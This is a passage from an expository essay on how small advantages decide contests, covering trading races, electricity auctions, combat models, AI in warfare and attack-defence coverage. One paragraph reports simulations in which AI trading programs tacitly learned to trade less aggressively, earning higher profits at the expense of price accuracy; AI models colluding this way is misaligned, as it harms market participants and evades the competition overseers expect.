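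A small disadvantage can also make people give up. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), where players bid in two stages, total bids exceeded the value of the prize about 10% of the time, yet many players bid nothing. In what Chowdhury and colleagues call the discouragement effect, weaker players try less because they expect to lose, so stronger players can try less too. Caps on bids and tie-breaking rules that favour the weaker side reduce the effect.

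## Trading and auctions

Racing to trade first on the same news is close to an all-pay auction, because all the traders pay for fast equipment but only the fastest profits from each piece of news. Other traders make a living from forecasts barely better than a coin toss. Small gaps also decide who gets paid in auctions where the organiser must solve a hard optimisation problem to find the winners.

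### How latency arbitrage works

Most stock exchanges keep a list of offers to buy and sell, called an order book, and process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Market makers are firms that post both kinds of offer and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and Ben, a market maker, offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 on the second one.

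1. A large purchase on the first exchange raises the price there to £10.02.
2. Ben's offer on the second exchange is now out of date, or stale, so he sends a message to cancel it.
3. Anna and Cara see the same price change, and each sends an order to buy Ben's shares.
4. Anna's message arrives first. She buys the shares for £10,000, sells them for £10,020 and keeps £20.
5. Ben's cancellation and Cara's order arrive a moment later and fail.

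Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. Anna's profit is the same whether she wins by a second or by a millionth of a second.

Market makers lose money on stale offers even when all firms are equally fast. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on exchanges processing messages one at a time. If a market maker and four equally fast firms react to the same news, the four try to buy the stale offer while the market maker tries to cancel it. The order of arrival is random, so the cancellation comes first only one time in five. Market makers cover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

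### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so researchers can't use them to see who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used all of the about 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other on 43 days in 2015. They counted a race when several traders went for the same shares at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

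Traders raced an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute, over the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and light travels 1.5 to 3 km in that time. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one but was processed first because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

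These races made up about 22% of the trading volume in the largest companies, but the average race was worth only about £2. Even a race at the 90th percentile was worth about £7. The six most active firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them, since a race can have several losers.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure, which they extrapolate from nine weeks of British data, ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The races cost about £42 for every £1 million of shares traded, which a household would hardly notice. They matter more to large investors, because ending them would cut the cost of making an immediate trade by about 17%.

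### Being faster than the others

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether speed itself earns the profit. If it did, a firm could buy good equipment once and keep its income. They used data on 16 high-frequency trading firms and 25 large Swedish companies from 2010 to 2014, and measured how quickly each trading firm could react when another trader accepted one of its offers.

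Faster firms earned more, but once the analysis included each firm's speed rank, its speed in microseconds no longer made a significant difference. The estimated revenue was about 51,000 Swedish kronor a day for the fastest firm, 26,000 for the others in the top five and 11,000 for the rest. The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the opportunities, not because they made more per krona traded.

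The fastest reaction time among trading firms fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, yet revenue stayed just as concentrated. Every firm has to keep spending to hold its place, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from the higher speed.

Rank might also be correlated with other advantages, such as better programmers. Baron and colleagues therefore studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections. Firms that moved up in rank improved their revenue more than firms that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, however, so this is weak evidence on its own.

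### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out every trade at that price.

Tiny differences in speed would then hardly matter. If Anna is 5 microseconds faster than Cara, she can reach an earlier auction than Cara only if the news breaks in one particular 5-microsecond window. With auctions every tenth of a second, that happens once in 20,000 times. Otherwise they are in the same auction and compete on price. Their bids push the price of Ben's shares up to about £10.02, so he loses almost nothing even if his cancellation fails.

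Traders have objected to the idea. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) points out that traders wouldn't know whether an order had succeeded until the auction ended. The exchange would also need a new way to allocate shares when demand exceeds supply at the auction price. Allocating them in proportion to order size would encourage traders to order more than they want.

In March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions about every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared its 100 largest companies with South Korean ones. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and trading became more expensive overall. In less frequently traded shares, other trading costs fell enough to cancel out the increase.

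Citadel Securities, itself a large trading firm, concluded that the same switch made trading cheaper. The number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled from the year before. But the firm estimated the spread only indirectly, from short-term price swings, which shrank by 5.5%. The report gets its headline figure of 18% by assuming that the swings in Taiwan would otherwise have grown as they did in Hong Kong.

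The evidence that costs rose is somewhat stronger, because Indriawan and colleagues estimated spreads from actual orders and checked several time periods. Both studies have to separate the effects of the switch from those of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as far apart as those in the tenth-of-a-second proposal, so neither study shows how that proposal would work.

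Both studies found that trading volume rose after the switch. Exchanges earn more when volume is higher, which helps explain why few want batch auctions. In 2021 Cboe, a US exchange operator, got permission to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there too.

### Thin statistical edges

About 80% of races are still profitable or break even a second later. Many other trading strategies win only slightly more often than they lose. Aquilina and colleagues cite Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who said the firm was right 50.75% of the time, and the head of the trading firm Virtu, who said 51 to 52% of trades were profitable.

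In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a rule that explains how such a small edge can be valuable:

information ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets per year).

The information ratio is a fund's average yearly return above its benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For bets that win or lose the same amount, skill is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right, so a trader who is right 50.75% of the time has a skill of 0.015.

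The table applies the accumulation rule to a year of bets, comparing a stock picker who makes a few good bets with a fund that makes many slightly favourable ones.

| Trader | Right | Independent bets per year | Information ratio | Chance of beating the benchmark in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock picker | 55% | 20 | 0.45 | 67% |
| Fund | 50.75% | 250 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Fund | 50.75% | 10,000 | 1.5 | 93% |

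As with the farmer's wheat fields, a common cause limits the value of extra bets. If the luck on every two of the fund's 10,000 bets has a correlation of just 0.001, the information ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.45, the same as the stock picker's.

Crowding, when many funds make the same bets, can create this kind of correlation. In August 2007, many funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which hurt others with similar shares. Crowding also reduces skill, because rivals' trades move the price before a fund can act on its forecast.

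A small edge is profitable only for traders with very low costs. Suppose the price moves 1% up or down on each bet. A trader who is right 50.75% of the time gains an average of 0.015% per bet. If each bet costs 0.01%, only a third of the gain is left, and the information ratio for 10,000 bets falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The average spread in the London data was just over 0.03%, so a trader who paid it on every bet would lose money.

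Competition may erode an edge less when the traders are learning programs. In 2025 Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported simulations in which AI traders with private information learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, so they earned higher profits and prices reflected less of what they knew. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real markets.

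### Electricity auctions

Some auctions are hard to run even when nobody is racing. In many US electricity markets, an operator collects offers from power stations each day and decides which will run the next day. Many stations cost money to start and can't run below a minimum output, so the operator can't simply accept the cheapest offers until it has enough power. This scheduling problem is called unit commitment.

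SEMO, the Irish market operator, explains in its guide *Solver Choice in the SEM* that one generator has 16 possible on-off patterns over four hours and two generators have 256. With 276 generators and 24 hours, the number of patterns has almost 2,000 digits. Modern software avoids checking most of them, but Grossmann, Lima and colleagues (2025) still describe the problem as challenging and potentially slow to solve. Operators have only a few hours, so they usually accept a schedule that is close to the best.

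*Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) used demand data from a Californian utility and 17 generators to show that schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual generators very different profits. This mattered little when one company owned all the generators, but in a market the choice between schedules with nearly equal costs determines who earns money.

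*Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) compares schedules built from the real offers of 276 generators in New England. The best schedule cost about $8.07 million. An older method produced 11 others that cost 0.53 to 1.82% more. Under each of these, between 109 and 141 generators earned a different amount than under the best schedule.

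Even tiny gaps had large effects on prices. Better software found a schedule that cost only $398 (0.005%) more than the best one, but the price of electricity in one hour was $114.95 per megawatt-hour under that schedule instead of $59.72. This can happen because the hourly price depends on which generator would supply the next unit of power, and a small change in the schedule can change which generator that is.

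Two generators made identical offers and got identical treatment in the best schedule, yet every near-optimal schedule from the better software treated them differently.

Narrowing the gap didn't reliably help either. In a more realistic version of the problem, where the goal was to maximise the total benefit to buyers and sellers, one schedule fell about $14,000 short of the best total of $10.87 million and changed generators' earnings by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour. Another fell only $73 short but changed earnings by an average of 24 cents.

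### What market operators did

Operators already made "make-whole" payments, which top up the income of any generator that runs at a loss according to its own offer. These payments also reduce the differences in earnings between schedules, because a generator that barely covers its costs ends up with zero profit whether or not it runs. In the New England data, they cut the average change in a generator's earnings from about $1,300–1,800 a day to $850–1,200. They did not reduce the largest changes, which ranged from $23,600 to $33,600 depending on the schedule.

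Generators can also distort their offers to collect side-payments. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, cites the example of JP Morgan, which agreed to a $410 million settlement over its bidding in California.

Operators also switched to the better software. PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, did so early, and California and Texas planned to follow. The better software usually produces cheaper schedules, but Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that only a fully optimal schedule would remove the differences in profit.

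Eldridge and colleagues later found that this depends on how the operator sets prices. Suppose a town needs slightly more than 225 megawatt-hours of electricity and has 15 generators that can each produce up to 25.

| Generators | Cost per megawatt-hour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap ones | $10 | Anything from 0 to 25 |
| Five medium ones | $15 | Either 0 or 25 |
| Five expensive ones | $25 | Anything from 0 to 25 |

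The best schedule runs all five cheap generators and four of the medium ones, and an expensive one supplies the tiny remainder. The total cost is the same whichever medium generator stays off. Under the standard rule, the price is the cost of the next unit of power, which is $25 because only an expensive generator can supply a little more. Each medium generator that runs makes $250, and the one that stays off makes nothing.

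Alternatively, the operator can keep the schedule but calculate the price from an easier problem in which generators can be partly on, much as Concorde allows a tour to use a fraction of a link. The fifth medium generator could then supply the next unit, so the price is $15. All the medium generators make zero profit whether they run or not, so it no longer matters to them which one the operator leaves out. The expensive generator needs a small top-up payment.

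To test the idea on larger systems, Eldridge and colleagues added up all the changes in generators' profits and consumers' gains between a near-optimal schedule and the best one they knew. With standard prices, the total averaged 10.1% of the schedule's cost on a standard test system and 0.80% on cases that used PJM data. With prices from a carefully built easier problem, it averaged 0.12% and 0.01%. They also proved that, with prices from the easier problem, the total is at most twice the schedule's certified gap plus four times the difference in cost between the schedule and the easier problem. They found no comparable limit for standard prices.

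US operators have adopted weaker versions of this idea, mainly by letting some quick-starting generators influence the price. The Midwest's version resembles a method that lets only the generators in the chosen schedule be partly on. In the tests, that method did better than standard pricing on the PJM cases (0.48%) but much worse on the test system (25.1%). Economists still disagree about which pricing rule is best overall, because a rule that keeps profits stable may have other drawbacks.

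### Why honest bidding can require the exact optimum

Near-optimal solutions can also give bidders a reason to lie. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of that winner's presence. This payment rule makes honest bidding the best strategy if the auctioneer always finds the best allocation.

Suppose a town rents out two market stalls. Anna values the pair at $100, but one stall alone is worthless to her. Ben values the left stall at $60, and Cara values the right one at $60. The best allocation gives Ben and Cara the stalls they want, for a total value of $120. Without Ben, Anna would get both stalls, worth $100 to her. With him, the others get only Cara's $60. Ben pays the $40 difference and gains $20.

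Suppose the town uses a quick method that accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that still fits, and so on. If everyone bids honestly, Anna wins both stalls and Ben gets nothing. But if Ben bids $110, he wins the left stall and Cara gets the right one. Under the same payment rule he still pays $40, so he gains $20 by lying.

This is because Ben's gain always equals the total value of the allocation, counting his own true value and the others' bids, minus an amount he can't influence. So he wants that total to be as high as possible. If he bids honestly, an exact method finds the allocation with the highest total. A quick method may miss it, and a false bid can then lead the method to a better allocation.

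In 2000 the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied auctions where people can bid on combinations of items. They proved that if the auctioneer uses VCG payments with a method that sometimes fails to find the best allocation, then either some bidder can gain by lying or the method sometimes gives an absurd result, such as withholding an item from the only person who wants it.

A single bidder can't gain more by lying than the amount by which the honest result falls short of the optimum, because the total value can't exceed the optimum. In the example, that limit is $20. But with a total value of $10 billion, a gap of 0.1% could make a lie worth up to $10 million.

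Changing the payments can make bidders honest again without closing the gap. In 2002 Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham showed how to do this when each bidder wants only one particular combination, by having each winner pay the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example, Anna wins and pays $60. Ben would have to bid more than $100 to beat her, and would then pay $100 for a stall he values at $60, so he has no reason to lie. But the stalls still go to Anna, and the total value is $100 instead of $120.

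## Military combat

Losses in a battle carry over, unlike in trading, where a trader who loses one race can enter the next on equal terms. A destroyed tank can't fire back, so the side that falls behind does less damage from then on and falls further behind.

### The square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this into equations during the First World War. Suppose Red has R units and Green has G, all within range of each other, and every unit aims at one enemy at a time. If a red unit destroys r enemies per hour and a green unit destroys g, then

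dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that one quantity stays constant throughout such a battle:

rR² − gG².

The difference rR² − gG² stays constant because both terms shrink at the same rate, 2rgRG. If it is positive at the start, only Green can run out of units. Setting G to zero then gives the number of red survivors.

Suppose Red has 105 units, Green has 100, and all units are equally good. With this 5% edge in numbers, Red destroys Green's whole force and keeps √(105² − 100²) = √1025, or about 32 units.

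When the winning side has a small edge, the share of its force that survives is roughly the square root of twice that edge. The surviving share therefore rises most steeply when the two sides are nearly equal, whereas small differences have little effect near a flat maximum.

The effectiveness of units matters less than the number of them. If both sides start with 100 units and Red's are 5% more effective, Red has 22 left when Blue has none. Making every unit 10% more effective is worth about as much as having 5% more units.

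In MacKay's example, 200 red units fight 100 green units that are three times as effective. Red wins with 100 left, because 200² is more than 3 × 100². But if Green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, Green wins with 58 left.

Lanchester used the law to explain Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a general fight between equal ships, the 46 would win with about 23 left. Nelson planned to attack half the enemy line with 32 ships while the other eight delayed the rest. By Lanchester's calculation, the British would then win overall with about five ships left.

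### The linear law

The square law applies only when every unit can fire at the enemy. In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Artillery that fires blindly into an area hits fewer targets as the targets thin out. In both cases, MacKay finds that rR − gG stays constant, so numbers and quality count equally.

| Red units against 100 equally good green ones | Red survivors, square law | Red survivors, linear law |
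|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14 | 1 |
| 105 | 32 | 5 |
| 110 | 46 | 10 |
| 120 | 66 | 20 |

Under the linear law, the larger side's edge stays the same size throughout the battle, and luck can easily reverse it. If a side of 105 fights a side of 100 in a series of even duels, the larger side wins only about 64% of the time.

### What blurs the result

Luck also matters under the square law. If units are lost at random, at the average rates Lanchester assumed, 105 units beat 100 about 73% of the time. In a battle ten times as large, 1,050 units beat 1,000 about 97% of the time, because luck averages out more.

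Terrain can reverse the result. If Green fights from cover that makes Red's fire 10% less effective, Green wins with about nine of its 100 units left.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) points out that the basic law also assumes no reinforcements. If Red holds back 10 of its 105 units and sends them in when the other 95 are down to 50, it still wins, but with 11 left instead of 32. If it waits until only 40 remain, it loses. It also loses if the ten units take a wrong turn and arrive that late, a mishap of the kind soldiers call friction. The model makes reserves look wasteful because it assumes commanders know everything in advance. MacKay notes that tactical considerations outside the model suggest always keeping some.

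Withdrawal weakens this result the most, since few armies fight to the last unit. If Green retreats after losing 30 of its 100 units, Red has lost 28 of its 105, so the battle ends at 77 against 70 with about equal losses. Willingness to continue then matters more than the 5% advantage in numbers. For example, if Red withdraws at 26% losses and Green at 30%, Red withdraws first.

### Missile salvos

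Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire. Missiles arrive in a few large volleys, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, proposed a different model for them. Suppose A ships face B enemy ships. Each enemy ship fires m accurate missiles, each defending ship stops s of them, and it takes h hits to sink a ship. The defenders then lose

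(mB − sA) / h

ships, though never fewer than zero or more than A. Both sides fire at once, so the same sum applies to the other fleet.

In a simple example, two fleets, Red and Blue, have ten ships each. Every ship fires four missiles and stops three, and one hit sinks a ship. Each fleet faces 40 missiles and stops 30, so ten get through and both fleets sink. The table shows what happens if Red has a small advantage.

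| Red's advantage | Red ships left | Blue ships left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Each ship fires 4.4 missiles | 0 | 0 |
| Each ship stops 3.2 missiles | 2 | 0 |
| Each ship stops 3.3 missiles | 3 | 0 |
| One extra ship | 4 | 0 |

Improving the defence by about 7% saves two ships, while adding 10% more firepower saves none because Blue would have sunk anyway. The damage is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either can change the damage a lot. *Effects of lethality on naval combat models* (Armstrong, 2004) quotes a passage in which Hughes called the results "very parameter dependent" and doubted that detailed simulations would mean much until researchers understood the basic pattern.

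Tougher ships make the exchange less sensitive. If each ship takes two hits to sink, the equal fleets keep five ships each, and a Red fleet that stops 3.2 missiles per ship keeps six to Blue's five.

Chance makes outcomes less predictable in this model too. Suppose each missile fired at Blue has a 25% chance of getting through and each missile fired at Red has a 20% chance, all independently, and every hit lands on a different ship until none remain. Blue then loses its whole fleet 56% of the time and Red 27% of the time. On average, 1.1 blue ships and 2.3 red ships survive, but these averages are a poor guide to how often either fleet is wiped out. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* similarly found that the average number of survivors can be highly misleading.

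The two models can apply to different parts of one battlefield. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) treats the cheap drones used in Ukraine as salvos. An operator flying one drone at a time can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to shoot back. Large formations within the drones' reach attract more attacks, so troops have to spread out. Davis argues that Lanchester's case for concentrating forces applies only after an army has suppressed the enemy's drones, during the short time it needs to take or hold a position.

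### Tests against real battles

Testing these laws requires daily records of both sides' strength and losses, which are very rare, according to *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995). Most studies use data from two Second World War battles, the German Ardennes offensive in the winter of 1944–45 and the tank battle at Kursk in 1943.

Bracken used a formula in which a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's strength raised to a power p times its own strength raised to a power q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law for unaimed fire has p = 1 and q = 1. Researchers look for the values of p and q that best fit the combat records.

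*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither Lanchester law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, though none particularly well, which explains why earlier studies had found such different exponents.

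The fit also depends on which units are counted as taking part. When Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, counted only the forces that actually fought each day at Kursk, the linear law accounted for about 62% of the variation in losses and the square law for only 29%. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that Lanchester's equations failed when tested on the two battles.

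MacKay is not surprised by the poor fit. The model describes constant slaughter at close quarters, when nobody keeps good records. Good records tend to come from a series of small, separate engagements. The tests therefore show that the square law is a poor guide to a campaign, but not that it is wrong for a single clash in the open.

Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles, cited by MacKay, suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75. With those powers and equal quality, a force of 105 units would beat a force of 100 with about one survivor instead of 32.

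### Biddle on how armies fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than moderate differences in numbers or technology. Standard measures of material strength predicted the winners of 20th-century wars little better than a coin toss.

Biddle argues that modern firepower quickly destroys troops in the open, and that armies survive it by using what he calls the modern system. Troops spread out, stay under cover and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. Better weapons gain little against an army that does this well, because it offers few targets, but they are devastating against an army that does it badly.

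One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when a British attack with far more tanks and aircraft failed to break through deep German positions near Caen. In Lanchester's terms, good tactics determine how many units can fire at all, and they change r and g by large factors, much more than a 5% edge in equipment would.

One objection to Biddle's argument is that skill is hard to measure before a battle, so it can be used to explain any result afterwards. Even if he is right, a small material edge could still matter between two equally skilled armies.

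Drones may be a harder test. Davis argues that dispersed troops still have to come together to take ground, and that cheap drones now hit them whenever they do. Protection has improved much more slowly than weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, Biddle saw the war in Ukraine as an evolution of earlier wars, with results still depending heavily on how well troops dispersed and dug in.

### Would better AI be decisive?

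In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the US military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their reasoning starts from the square law.

The German Me 262 jet of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but under the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have cancelled out that advantage. The RAND team suspects that a ninefold advantage is about the largest anyone can expect over a capable rival. It also estimates that the price of one crewed Chinese J-20 could buy 4.7 robotic fighters. Under the same law, outnumbering an opponent by 4.7 to one makes up for a 22-fold disadvantage in quality.

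In ScienceBlog's example, 950 cheap drones fight 300 jets that are nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the drones win with about 300 left. If the drones can't all attack at once and the linear law applies instead, the jets destroy all 950 and lose about 106. MacKay shows that a small force of far better units can at least do well early in a battle, because it has plenty of targets while the larger force can't use its numerical advantage.

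If the square law applies, a small edge in AI helps less than the same edge in production. Software that lets each aircraft destroy enemies 5% faster helps about as much as having 2.5% more aircraft.

The RAND team also expects deception to limit what better AI can find out. A side can use AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements. Even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard. Worst cases matter here because the enemy chooses the decoys.

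Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI that matches or exceeds people generally. An enemy that keeps its choices unpredictable can beat even a perfect planner some of the time, just as random play in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against any opponent. Even the best route through a well-prepared defence brings heavy losses. The German attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but quicker Allied commanders could have cut it off, and a better planner could have found the best gamble but not removed the risk.

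However, random play guarantees only the value of the game, which can favour the side with better weapons or faster reactions. Weisiger accepts that speed would bring real gains but expects rivals to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine did by using jamming and nets against drones. Advanced systems would also be obvious targets, so an army could use them only as fast as it could replace them.

Others think speed matters more. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that small military staffs working with AI produced more workable options than larger traditional staffs, and did so faster. It calls speed a substitute for force size. But a staff that produces options faster won't necessarily win more battles. Faster decisions would matter most in a salvo exchange, where a fleet that sinks the enemy before the enemy can fire takes no losses.

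Jim Mitre presented RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to the US Senate in March 2025. The first problem is that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences. The evidence on small edges has little bearing on this problem, because such a weapon would be a new capability rather than a slight improvement on an old one.

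The belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous whether or not it is correct. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by that belief is a serious risk to the United States. They would put more effort into making the country's AI industry resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

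## Attack and defence when almost everything is covered

A cyberattack can disable an enemy's defences through a single way in, so the defenders have to close every one. Burglars and smugglers have the same advantage, since they need only one unlocked window or unwatched beach. When defenders have to cover everything, a defence that is 99% complete may be almost useless.

### One opening among a thousand

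Suppose a network has n points where an attacker could get in, and each has a small chance g of being open. This chance is the residual gap, the part of the defence that is still uncovered when most of it is done. If the points are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

(1 − g)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ng).

The table uses 1,000 points.

| Security of each point | Average number of openings | Chance that all points hold |
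|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Improvements are worth more the closer the defence is to complete, which is the opposite of a flat maximum. Cutting the gap at each point from 1% to 0.9% raises the chance that every point holds by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Cutting it from 0.1% to zero raises that chance by 63 percentage points.

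The calculation assumes the attacker can test every point. A burglar who has time to try only one of 1,000 windows, each 99.9% secure, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. Computer networks are harder to protect than houses partly because software can test every entry point in minutes.

The last openings also take the most searches to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search turns up one of them at random, including flaws the searcher already knows. Finding the first 50 takes about 69 searches on average, and finding the last one after the other 99 takes 100 more. Real flaws also differ in how hard they are to spot, so the last ones found tend to be obscure.

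### Layers

A defender who can't make one barrier perfect can put several in a row. If an attacker sends 100 warheads and a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, ten get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 38,000. A second, equally effective independent layer cuts the average to one, and a third cuts it to 0.1, which raises the chance of stopping all 100 to about 90%.

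These figures assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of the warheads travel among decoys that fool every layer, and each layer misses 5.3% of the rest. One layer still stops 90% of the warheads, but three stop only 95%, compared with 99.9% if they failed independently. Adding more layers hardly helps, because the 5% among the decoys still get through.

A common cause can also affect the whole attack at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the decoys work for every warhead and a 95% chance that they work for none. Three layers still let through five warheads on average, but they stop all 100 about 94% of the time. If each warhead's decoys worked or failed separately, they would stop all 100 only 0.6% of the time. Failures shared across warheads therefore help a defender who needs to stop every one, unlike failures shared between layers, which make that harder.

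### Weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds the stretch of dike along their own land. Water comes over the lowest stretch, so that stretch alone determines how well the island is protected. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem and contrasted it with a best-shot problem, in which only the best attempt counts.

An attacker needs to break through at only one point (a best-shot problem), while the defender has to hold every point (a weakest-link problem). The economists Derek Clark and Kai Konrad studied this kind of contest in 2007. Under Tullock's formula, if both sides put the same effort into each of ten points, the defender holds any one of them half the time but all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. To hold all ten half the time, the defender has to win at each point 93% of the time. That takes 14 times the attacker's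 effort in a raffle (r = 1) but only 30% more in a decisive contest (r = 10).

Defending everything may not be worth the cost. Suppose both sides value the prize equally, the contest at each of three points is a raffle, and each side chooses its best spending at every point given the other's. The first-order conditions hold when each side spends a sixteenth of the prize's value at each point. The defender would then pay 18.75% of the prize's value for a 12.5% chance of keeping it, and would do better to give up.

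### More investment can favour attack, then defence

The defender's disadvantage depends on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that equal growth in both sides' spending often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker is left with an average of

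A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker.

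Near the end of the table, finding one more flaw helps the defender far more than the attacker. If each side has found 98 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about two it can use. If the defender finds a 99th, that number halves, but if the attacker does, it rises by only 1%. Even so, a defender who has fixed 99 flaws is not safe from an attacker who also knows 99, because there is a 99% chance that the attacker knows the remaining one.

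Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division per side, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly across the crossing points, and the attacker concentrates its own at a few of them.

- With one division each, 0.8 of a division gets through.
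- With two or three each, 1.2 divisions get through.
- With five each, none do.

The defender doesn't need to fill every crossing here, because fighting from cover doubles its strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have held out better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was one reason its fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover everything, and new flaws can prevent that. Software companies keep adding code, so defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's extended model, the defender has the advantage if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when they use similar automated tools.

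### Missile defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the same pattern. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, 10 missiles out of 100 get through and 20 out of 200, so doubling both sides' forces doubles the damage. To stop everything, a defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

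The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that American defences have little ability to stop one North Korean nuclear missile, or ten launched in quick succession, and will probably not improve much within 15 years. Such a defence gives decisive protection "only once it is nearly perfect", because a single warhead could kill a million people. A 90% chance of stopping all ten missiles requires a 99% chance of stopping each one.

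The existing system has 44 interceptors, which collide with warheads in space. If each has a 50% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, firing four at each of ten warheads stops all ten about 52% of the time. But if each warhead travels with three convincing decoys, the defence faces 40 targets and can fire a second interceptor at only four of them. The chance of stopping all ten warheads falls to about one in 1,000. Convincing decoys are cheap because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in the vacuum of space.

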